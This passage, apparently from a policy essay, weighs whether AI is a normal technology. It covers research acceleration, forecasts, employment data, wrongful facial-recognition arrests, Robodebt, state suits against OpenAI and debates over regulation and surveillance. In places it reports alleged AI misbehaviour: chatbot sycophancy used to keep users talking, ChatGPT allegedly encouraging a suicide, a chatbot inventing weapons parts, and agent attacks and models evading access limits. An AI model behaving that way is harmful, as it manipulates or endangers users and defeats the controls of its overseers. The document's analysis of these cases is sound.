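More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR unusual access. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

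Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret what they had seen. Recursive self-improvement also requires the speedup to keep growing, so doubling the pace of research once isn't enough. If AI makes research twice as fast and the speedup stays at two, each year's worth of progress at the old pace takes six months, and that time doesn't shrink any further.

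Still, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 judgement that the field was nowhere close now looks overconfident. The speed limits they describe are also weakest inside AI companies, where researchers invent a tool, adopt it the same week and reorganise their work around it without needing a regulator's approval or having to retrain a profession. Work there could accelerate rapidly even while hospitals and courts change very slowly.

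### The record of the forecasters

People have recently expected too little of AI, although a sceptic might answer that they have always expected too much. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, did about as badly as the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

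Some of the forecasts were about revenue, which is harder to dismiss than benchmark scores. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd counted $100 billion by July. Spending on that scale means that customers are using the technology outside laboratories, though it doesn't mean that they have become more productive.

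In January, Cotra expected a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March, after Opus 4.6, she wrote that this already felt much too conservative. METR's figure in November was up to 27 hours. The newer tasks are harder, so the two numbers aren't quite comparable, but her January forecast may have been better than her March correction. People can over-correct after a surprise, and past underestimates don't guarantee that the next forecast will also be too low.

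### Many users, small effects so far

ChatGPT's growth has picked up since Narayanan and Kapoor stressed in their guide that it had slowed sharply once the product ran out of curious early users. OpenAI had 100 million weekly users in 2023, more than 800 million in October 2025 and, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 1.2 billion in September 2026. A month later, Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users.

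They have a good answer, which is that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its effects depend on how much they use it and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day. Most American doctors said they used AI, but this included dictating notes. About 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan reports in his slides that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI makes those hours a quarter more productive, the gain across all work is between 0.125% and 0.875%. These figures are old, and usage has probably risen a good deal since.

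Studies of employment in 2026 point in different directions:

- **United States.** Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI 19% below that of their peers.
- **France.** The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in the total number of employees.
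- **Canada.** Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in November 2026. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

The Canadian result is a reason for caution about the other two. If young people are losing out even in jobs that AI hardly touches, something else must be responsible for part of the decline, perhaps a weak economy or the end of a hiring boom. But a general slump doesn't easily explain why the American and French declines are larger in occupations more exposed to AI. Employers may be keeping their current staff but using AI instead of hiring beginners. That would be a real effect, and it could become a large one because hiring fewer beginners now would leave fewer experts later. So far, however, none of the three studies has found mass displacement, and the labour market is still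 the best evidence for the view that AI is a normal technology.

### A technology that can do every job

*AI is not a normal technology*, by the blogger theahura (2026), is the most forceful reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It accepts their history of past technologies but denies that it applies to AI. It compares AI to a car that could do anything. An ordinary car transforms transport but doesn't change how baristas make coffee, while this one would. If AI can do every job better than a person, and whoever does a job better ends up doing it, then AI, unlike electricity, will also take any new jobs it creates and the jobs after those.

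The argument that AI will replace human workers assumes that AI will do everything better than people and that employers will then have no reason to hire them. Most people would dispute the first premise, but progress in mathematics and programming has made it harder to dismiss. The second is weaker than it looks. Radiologists keep their jobs even though no one has identified a skill at which they outperform AI, because hospitals, insurers, courts and patients all influence who reads a scan. AI could also be better at everything but too scarce to do everything, in which case companies would use it where it was most valuable and hire people for the rest.

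Neither point is very reassuring about freedom. People who kept their jobs only because a law required a human signature would have little leverage if the government could change that law. Wages for the remaining work could also be low. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human labour would still be needed even if AI took over every task people do today, and they point out that the industrial revolution also changed nearly all work. They assume that people will have other work to move to, which theahura disputes.

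The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately end their analysis at a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and say of what follows, "We do not know." That limit is reasonable for policy over the next couple of decades. The existential claim, however, concerns permanent outcomes, which slow change can also produce. Slow diffusion would give people time to respond, but they might not do so. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues works just as well if automation takes fifty years, as long as people lose their influence by the end.

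Critics of the technology industry also object to the word "normal". Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, agrees that people who predict doom exaggerate what AI can do. But she thinks calling AI normal presents it as inevitable progress, when companies and governments chose to build it and the public could still refuse it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism too, so they and Watters disagree mostly about whether societies should adapt to AI or refuse it.

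### Evidence that could change minds

Narayanan and Kapoor say they have tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. Some of the observations below come from those predictions and others from the evidence on speed.

| What to watch | Would favour the normal view | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of research inside AI companies | Stays near twice the old rate even as time horizons grow | Keeps rising, with each gain bringing the next one sooner |
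| Tasks that need judgement | Models still design evaluations that METR's staff find useless | Models do as well as they do at coding |
| Working hours spent with AI | Rise slowly, and slowest where mistakes are dangerous | Rise steeply within a few years, including in medicine and law |
| Employment in exposed jobs | The losses among young people stop or turn out to have other causes | Experienced workers lose jobs too, and total numbers fall |
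| Forecasting and persuasion | Trained people with simple tools keep up with the best AI | AI clearly beats them |
| Control | Ordinary limits on access hold as models improve | Models repeatedly get past well-built limits |

According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan also said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Agents that finish a day's programming are a step towards such an assistant, but programming is the kind of work in which agents can most easily check their own results.

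The evidence in the table will arrive at different times. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, employment figures change only after a long process in which companies build products, customers buy them and managers reorganise the work. Recursive self-improvement would begin at the start of that process, in a few laboratories that keep their most informative data secret. Ordinary employment figures in 2027 would therefore be good evidence against sudden mass unemployment, but weak evidence that no discontinuity was under way.

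## The case for putting present, measurable harms first

A few companies hold much of the evidence about recursive self-improvement, and outsiders can't check it. Some critics, including Timnit Gebru, would rather start from court files and public inquiries. Gebru, a computer scientist, left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the dangers of large language models. In March 2023 Gebru, Emily Bender and the paper's two other listed authors responded to the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause. They wrote that automated systems were already doing harm and blamed the people and companies that deploy them rather than imagined digital minds. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers.

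Branko Marcetic made a similar case in Jacobin during the alarm of September 2026, in *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here*. He doesn't object to investigating rogue agents, but he thinks the argument about superintelligence largely misses the point, because flawed software is already doing immense damage. His best example is a near miss that CNN reported. In the spring, an American military analyst used a chatbot to write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot invented parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, and planes had taken off before officials looked into the report and called off the operation.

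The argument for dealing with present harms first is partly moral, because identifiable people have lost their liberty, their income or a fair hearing and need help now. It is also practical, because officials can check whether wrongful arrests have fallen since a police rule changed, but nobody can check whether a policy has lowered the risk of an AI takeover from 5% to 4%.

People can put present harms first without denying existential risk. *UN rights chief* (Sharma, 2026) reported that in February Türk named inequity, bias and discrimination as the biggest human-rights risks from AI. Seven months later, he gave his existential warning. Present harms also bear directly on freedom. A false arrest is plainly interference, and a benefits agency that can declare anyone a debtor and leave them to disprove it dominates all its claimants, including those it never writes to.

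The cases differ a good deal in how much anyone has proved.

| Case | Kind of system | Established | Alleged or unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrests, United States | Facial recognition | Police jailed innocent people after false matches | Whether police are liable in the suits still running |
| Robodebt, Australia | A simple averaging formula | The scheme was illegal and the debts were false | Little about the scheme itself |
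| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | A risk-scoring model | The state wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents | How much of the harm was due to the model |
| Job applications, United States | Software that scores applicants | Very many applications pass through it | Whether it discriminates |
| ChatGPT, United States | A large language model | Several users died after long or risky conversations | Whether the chatbot caused their deaths, and whether OpenAI misled the public |

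### Arrests that begin with a lookalike

A facial-recognition search compares a picture of a suspect with those in a database and returns the most similar faces. It can return lookalikes even if the suspect isn't in the database. If the software wrongly matched two strangers only once in a million comparisons, a search of ten million photographs would still produce ten false matches on average, and the people matched would all resemble the suspect.

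That resemblance can mislead the people who are supposed to check the result. Yu and Wessler, lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describe cases in which police put the software's match in a photo line-up beside people who looked less like the suspect, and the witness picked the match. At least seven wrongful arrests happened this way. In other cases an officer compared the two photographs and accepted the match.

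Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail in 2021 over thefts in Maryland, a state she had never been to. Someone had withdrawn thousands of dollars from other people's accounts at Maryland banks. A bank investigator sent a security-camera image to an email list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran it through facial recognition and replied with Williams's name. Detectives did not check whether she could have been in the state. She lost her job, and when the last charges were dropped in December, the jail released her with no phone and no money, halfway across the country from home. This account comes from her lawyers, but the authorities did drop every charge.

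This harm also depended heavily on how police used the software's matches. Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber, is suing over his 2024 arrest on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. According to ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), police didn't tell the court that an employee had described the suspect as a regular customer, or that a licence-plate camera search had found no trace of Dillon's car nearby. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that Angela Lipps was looking after four small children in Tennessee when US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. According to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026), her complaint alleges that police treated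 the match as sufficient grounds for the arrest and sought no supporting evidence.

Most of the people in the known cases are Black, and Yu and Wessler cite several studies that found more false matches among people of colour, women, the young and the old. Gebru helped start this line of research in 2018, when she and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They found error rates of up to 35% for darker-skinned women but below 1% for lighter-skinned men. Better software might close that gap, but it would not stop a detective from arresting someone who only looks like the suspect.

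Rules about evidence could help prevent wrongful arrests. More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using facial recognition. Under a settlement with a man its police had wrongly arrested, Detroit no longer lets officers request a warrant based only on a facial recognition match and a photo line-up, and Indiana has passed a similar law. The ACLU's April 2026 list includes three arrests by Detroit police, all before the 2024 settlement. This is encouraging, but three cases are very few, and later arrests may not have come to light yet, since Williams's took almost five years to become widely known.

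Rules seem to achieve little when nobody enforces them. When a detective in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, the police department already had a rule to treat face recognition matches only as leads. Osorio later showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge let his suit go ahead, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge has not yet decided whether the detective made such an arrest.

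### Welfare debts and job scores

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed far more people, using much simpler software. To find welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings, the government took each person's annual income from tax records, divided it by the year's 26 fortnights, and assumed the person had earned that amount in each one. People with irregular work could therefore appear to have under-reported their earnings even if they had reported them correctly.

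Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job. In the second half she claims A$500 a fortnight and correctly reports no income. Averaging spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, she appears entitled to only A$75 a fortnight. After 13 fortnights she has a calculated debt of A$5,525, though she owes nothing. She would then have to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from years earlier. The benefit rates in this example are invented, but the scheme averaged income this way.

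Australia's robodebt scheme wrongly claimed almost A$2 billion from around 450,000 people, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. It ran from 2016 until a court ruled it illegal in 2019. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reports that a royal commission found the scheme had pushed vulnerable people further into debt and caused multiple suicides. The commission called it a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in InDaily Queensland's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025).

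The government has been slow to repair the harm. It cancelled or refunded A$1.76 billion of debts, according to The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal*, and paid A$112 million in compensation in 2022. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* confirms that a court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026. That was nearly seven years after the scheme ended, and if all 450,000 people shared the A$475 million equally, each would get a little over A$1,000.

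In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents from 2005 to 2019, often demanding a whole year's benefit back over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials investigated the highest-scoring applicants without knowing why they had scored highly. A parliamentary inquiry called the result an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021. The Dutch data-protection regulator also fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. It is harder to establish how much of the harm the model caused, because the authority had treated families harshly for years before it had the model.

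These affairs show that a state can do serious harm without advanced AI. Robodebt's central calculation was a division that any clerk could do. Automating it removed the clerks, who might have noticed that the answer made no sense, and with them the limit that a shortage of clerks puts on how many people a government can pursue. Davidson and his co-authors fear that cheap AI labour will one day let leaders use legal powers against everyone at once, and Robodebt was a crude early version of this. But if such a simple calculation can do so much damage, regulating "AI" may be the wrong way to prevent it. Rules about evidence, appeals and the burden of proof would have protected the victims whatever software the government used.

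Türk's office recommended some rules of this kind in June 2026. They include independent assessments before governments buy such systems and a right to contest decisions made with AI, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. The office also wants states not to use AI in policing, border control and welfare where they can't effectively reduce the risks.

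Hiring software may cause harm that is much harder to see. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday, got none of them, and alleges that its scoring of applicants discriminates by race, age and disability. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide age discrimination claim. Workday denies that its software discriminates. It told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue, so if Mobley is right, the number of people affected could be enormous. Almost none of them would know, because a rejected applicant usually has no way to tell a biased score from stronger competition.

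### The states' suits against OpenAI

The alleged harms from chatbots are newer and much less certain. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, and eight more states sued the company on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge in October was that the company made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. The states also object to the collection of children's data and say OpenAI exploited sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, to keep people talking.

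The gravest allegations concern deaths. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him and helped him plan. It also describes Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager who died after ChatGPT allegedly told him he could safely combine two drugs, and a student who consulted the chatbot before a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Florida makes all these allegations "upon information and belief", meaning that its lawyers believe them but don't claim direct knowledge.

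The nine state suits are also less evidence than they appear. Florida takes its accounts of Raine and the university shooting largely from earlier suits by the victims' families. Iowa also relies on earlier suits by parents (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*), and the eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Some of the research Florida cites is weaker than its complaint implies. In one randomised study, people who used a chatbot got the wrong diagnosis about as often as people who diagnosed themselves. That counts against advertisements that present ChatGPT as a health adviser, but it doesn't show that the chatbot made anyone's judgement worse.

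OpenAI points to parental controls, break reminders and age-based protections. All the incidents may date from before August, when the company released a version for teenagers, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states doubt that the newer version is safer, and the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of its protections didn't work as intended. Shortly before the suits, Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, replied that the states refused to accept them.

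The suits have also brought the existential claim into consumer law. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that Idaho blames OpenAI for "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" and that some states want courts to restrict self-improving AI unless the company can show that the AI is aligned with human values. California's suit, filed in November, is entirely about the Hugging Face attack, which it says involved hundreds of agents over two and a half days. California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and blames the company for using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Gebru and Bender also held the company responsible, rather than the machine, in 2023. The privacy group EPIC concludes from Florida's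 case that "No law has an AI exemption." If courts agree, governments can deal with some failures of control without first settling whether AI threatens humanity.

### What the incident counts leave out

Two public projects try to count AI harm worldwide. A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news stories, and editors group those about the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a more automated monitor that gathers news articles and uses AI to classify them. The OECD calls an event an incident if it caused harm, and a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm.

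The OECD monitor lists Türk's September speech as a hazard. Its entry, *UN Human Rights Chief Warns of Existential AI Risks*, gives the type of harm as "Physical (death)". According to the entry's AI-generated explanation, no harm has occurred and the article is about a warning. The label therefore follows the monitor's definition, but a researcher who counted hazards involving death would count a speech. The operation against the Chinese ship would also be a hazard by that definition, and it came far closer to killing someone.

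Counts based on news reports also miss cases that the news doesn't cover. The ACLU knew of 14 wrongful arrests in April 2026 and 15 in June, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March. The ACLU's April list omits Osorio, whom police arrested in 2024. Lauren Yu told Davis Vanguard in *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026) that there was "no telling" how many others there were. People who plead guilty to get out of jail, or never learn that police used facial recognition, are especially unlikely to appear in these counts. Counting each incident once also hides its size. Robodebt, with its 450,000 victims, can be one entry, and so can a chatbot that insults a single customer.

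Not knowing how often AI systems are used is at least as serious a problem. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be a much higher error rate in ten thousand police searches than in ten million, and nobody publishes a national total of searches. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. But ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled over about the same period, so incidents per user may have fallen. Some of the increase may also reflect journalists' growing interest in AI.

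Deaths linked to chatbots raise the same problem. About nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, about 108,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, then more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Nobody outside the company can say how many of them the chatbot steered towards help and how many it made worse. A transcript can be strong evidence about one death, and may be all a court needs, but it can't show whether ChatGPT causes more deaths than it prevents.

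### Risks with no record

The main objection to putting measurable harms first is that past harms can't reveal the risk of an unprecedented one. The absence of nuclear war deaths since 1945 doesn't show that nuclear weapons are safe. The record for AI is also short, with only four years since ChatGPT's release. If the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe were constant, four years without one would rule out only a risk above about 53% a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even a century without one would rule out only a risk above about 3% a year. The risk probably isn't constant, since Hubinger and Amodei fear systems that don't exist yet.

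Those who would put measurable harms first can answer that a risk nobody has to measure can justify anything. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means an average of 8,000 deaths, far more than all the deaths in the suits against OpenAI. At one in a thousand, the average is eight million. No police record or medical trial could show that either guess was wrong, so whoever offers the largest number would always win the argument over priorities. Estimates for Carlsmith's argument vary from about 1% to 77%, too wide a range for setting a budget.

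This is a good answer to people whose case rests on multiplying a probability by the size of the harm. It is less effective against people who describe a mechanism and say what its early stages would look like. Nuclear regulators rarely have a meltdown to study, so they examine near misses and estimate how many further failures would have turned each one into a meltdown. Researchers can study the Hugging Face attack and the Claude incidents in a similar way to assess the risk of takeover, and the American operation against the Chinese ship to assess the risk of accidental war. These cases don't establish a probability, but they put some limits on the guesswork.

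Requiring measurement would also have failed many of the victims it is meant to protect. In 2016 no database listed Robodebt, and the people who first complained about it had only their own letters and payslips. Someone who understood the averaging formula could have predicted the harm before the government sent any letters. If that kind of reasoning is good enough to stop a welfare scheme, it also has some value for more advanced AI, although the reasoning there takes more steps and more of them are uncertain.

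The evidence required for a policy should depend partly on how much harm the policy itself could do. An outside audit of an AI company is cheap and reversible, so a plausible account of how AI could cause harm may be enough to justify requiring one. A policy that gave governments lasting powers to monitor everyone's computers would need much stronger evidence, because people would lose some of their freedom immediately and might never find out whether the danger had been real.

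## The view that fear of AI is itself a danger to freedom

Some critics expect fear of AI to produce such lasting powers. They think people could give up real freedoms to escape an imagined danger, and a few think this would be a bad trade even if the danger were real. Some of these critics expect the largest AI companies to benefit, because strict rules would shut out their competitors. Others expect governments to benefit, because they could use a global threat to justify surveillance of everyone.

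### Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of the argument about companies in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay on the website of a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. The firm invests in AI companies, so he could lose money if governments regulated them strictly. Shin (2023) reports in *Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that Andreessen wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

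Andreessen borrows an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed in 1983 that two groups supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for different reasons. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the legal shops closed. In the AI debate, Andreessen's Baptists sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone, and his bootleggers are companies that would profit from rules that keep competitors out. He thinks the bootleggers usually win and the result is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulation and uses it against newcomers.

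Andreessen's main example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but Andreessen says the big banks took over the reform and are now much larger. The example supports his argument less than he suggests, because several of those banks had already grown sharply in 2008, when they bought failing rivals, and big banks lobbied against much of the act.

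The mechanism is still plausible, because much of the cost of obeying a rule doesn't depend on a company's size. Audits and paperwork that cost $10 million a year would take 20% of revenue at a company that earns $50 million, but 0.02% at one that earns $50 billion. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting small companies. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from 2026, applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. ArcaMax reports that the duty to publish a safety framework began at $500 million in revenue, of which $10 million would be 2%.

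Large AI companies have asked for rules. OpenAI once advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that the companies don't need to capture the regulations because they originated them. But a warning can be true even if a company profits from it, and Andreessen accepts that self-interested "bootleggers" also exploit sincere "Baptists" who are right. He counts researchers as bootleggers if a university or think tank pays them to study AI risk, a standard that would equally cover investors in AI companies who argue against regulation.

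Andreessen's argument about speech concerns freedom more directly. He expects AI to become the "control layer for everything in the world", so whoever decides what AI may say will have enormous power over what people can read and think. Citing his experience with social media, he argues that once a system exists for restricting the worst content, governments and activists inevitably demand that it restrict more. But social media companies have also loosened restrictions. X cut back its moderation after Musk bought it in 2022, and Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025. Each reversal depended on one owner's decisions, however, so these examples do little to ease concerns about who controls speech.

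### Sacks's answer to the slowdown

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, used the capture argument against Amodei's essay within a day. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, since they were the ones building the most advanced systems. But he said they should stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or for an approval process that would replace product liability. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026) quotes his attack on the independence of METR, which he called "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

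Sacks was too quick to dismiss the antitrust problem. He told the companies they could simply "agree not to build" superintelligence, but competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law. Felstead (2026) had warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. Each company could lawfully slow down alone, but Coxon and Amodei think competitors would then overtake it. A narrow exemption for agreements on safety, but not on prices, would address much of the fear of a cartel.

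His alternative is liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products do. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* is very hostile to Sacks but agrees that liability is a key issue, because technology companies have long left other people to bear the harm from their products. From 9 December 2026, new European Union rules will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims won't have to prove that the maker was careless. Liability doesn't require an official to approve a model in advance, which protects the freedom to publish and compete. It works well for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but a company can't pay more than it owns, and there would be no court to sue in after a successful coup or human extinction.

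Sacks is less opposed to regulation than his first reply suggested. He favoured some transparency and auditing standards, provided that the auditors had no ties to any AI company, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's account of a Bloomberg interview, *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). His complaint about METR therefore supports having better auditors, and he and Amodei agree on more than their exchange implied. They still disagree about the danger. Sacks told CBS News that he thought the alarm was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins with AI wins", according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026).

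### Bostrom's vulnerable world

People who fear a surveillance state often cite Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but Bostrom thinks this may be luck. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories. If anyone could have made them at home from sand and a microwave oven, cities might not have survived the discovery.

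Ordinary policing would fail in that case, as an example with invented numbers shows. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, there would be 8,000 such people worldwide. Police who had a 99% chance of stopping each one would still miss about 80. To have an even chance of stopping all 8,000, they would need about a 99.991% chance of stopping each one. Deterrence would not help much against people willing to die.

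Bostrom considers four responses. Governments could restrict technological development, reduce the number of people with destructive motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, or create strong global governance. To show what preventive policing might involve, he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings and alerts officials to anything suspicious. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person per year, covering everyone would take less than 1% of the world's output.

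Bostrom did not propose that governments build the panopticon. He left the hypothesis open, although he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was false. Even if it is true, he argued, other considerations might outweigh the reason it gives us for more surveillance and global governance. He named the devices "freedom tags" to remind readers how a government might abuse them, and warned that merely building such a system would be risky because a later government could switch it on.

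But Bostrom did accept that universal surveillance might be justified if the alternative were the destruction of civilisation, and his critics are right to take that seriously. Much depends on who decides whether that condition has been met. A government that wanted to watch its citizens would have a strong incentive to claim that it had. A permanent surveillance state might also be an existential catastrophe itself.

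### Thiel and the world state

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, thinks the usual answer to every global danger is a global government, which he sees as a danger itself. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, he described such a government as the rule of the Antichrist, who would take over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon and win people's acceptance by offering peace and safety. For AI, he imagined a world government that controls every computer and records every keystroke in case somebody writes a dangerous program.

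Thiel doesn't deny that technology could cause a catastrophe, and he once gave money to the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. He claims that a totalitarian world state is also a catastrophe, and that people preoccupied with extinction neglect it. Caplan feared a world government too, for more secular reasons. Douthat pointed out that Thiel's own companies build tools that such a state could use. Thiel denied that he was helping to create one, but one of those companies, Palantir, sells software to police forces and intelligence agencies, so he has a financial interest in another kind of state power.

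The history of nuclear weapons is the best test of his argument, and it only partly supports it. After 1945 many scientists called for world government, and in 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. An arms race followed, then treaties and inspections of nuclear sites, but no world state. Fear did make several governments more secretive. An AI treaty could likewise let inspectors into data centres while leaving governments independent. That is much closer to what Amodei and Lifland want than to Thiel's keystroke recorder.

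### Fewer holders, bigger failures

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor raise a separate objection, which doesn't depend on anybody's bad motives, to nonproliferation, the policy of letting only a few approved organisations have powerful AI. Licences, export controls and bans on downloadable models all serve this aim. They argue that nonproliferation creates single points of failure, because thousands of products then depend on the same few models and a flaw in one model affects every product that uses it. They compare this with the early 2000s, when so many computers ran Windows that a single worm could spread around the world.

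They also think nonproliferation leaves society unprepared. If officials assume that only three companies have a dangerous capability, hospitals and power companies will have less reason to defend themselves against it. These organisations will then be vulnerable if someone steals a model or a foreign developer publishes an equally good one.

This argument is strong where AI can help defenders as well as attackers, as with software flaws. It is weaker for a technology like Bostrom's home-made bomb, where no defence works and each additional person who has it increases the risk of disaster. So the dispute is partly about which kind of technology AI will be, and the answer may differ between hacking, biology and military planning.

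### Licensing without a licensing law

Until 2026 these worries were mostly about the future. That June, President Trump asked developers, by executive order, to let the government examine powerful models before release. As the law professor J. Benton Heath explains in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, the National Security Agency assesses a model's hacking abilities under classified criteria. If the agency decides that the order covers the model, the government gets 30 days with it before the developer may share it with "trusted partners". The order doesn't define those partners or set a date for public release. Heath concedes that the order may have no effect, but he thinks it could let officials and a few companies keep a model to themselves indefinitely.

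The order is formally voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the action a chaotic ban on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. Since the government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether it was acting for safety or punishing a company it disliked.

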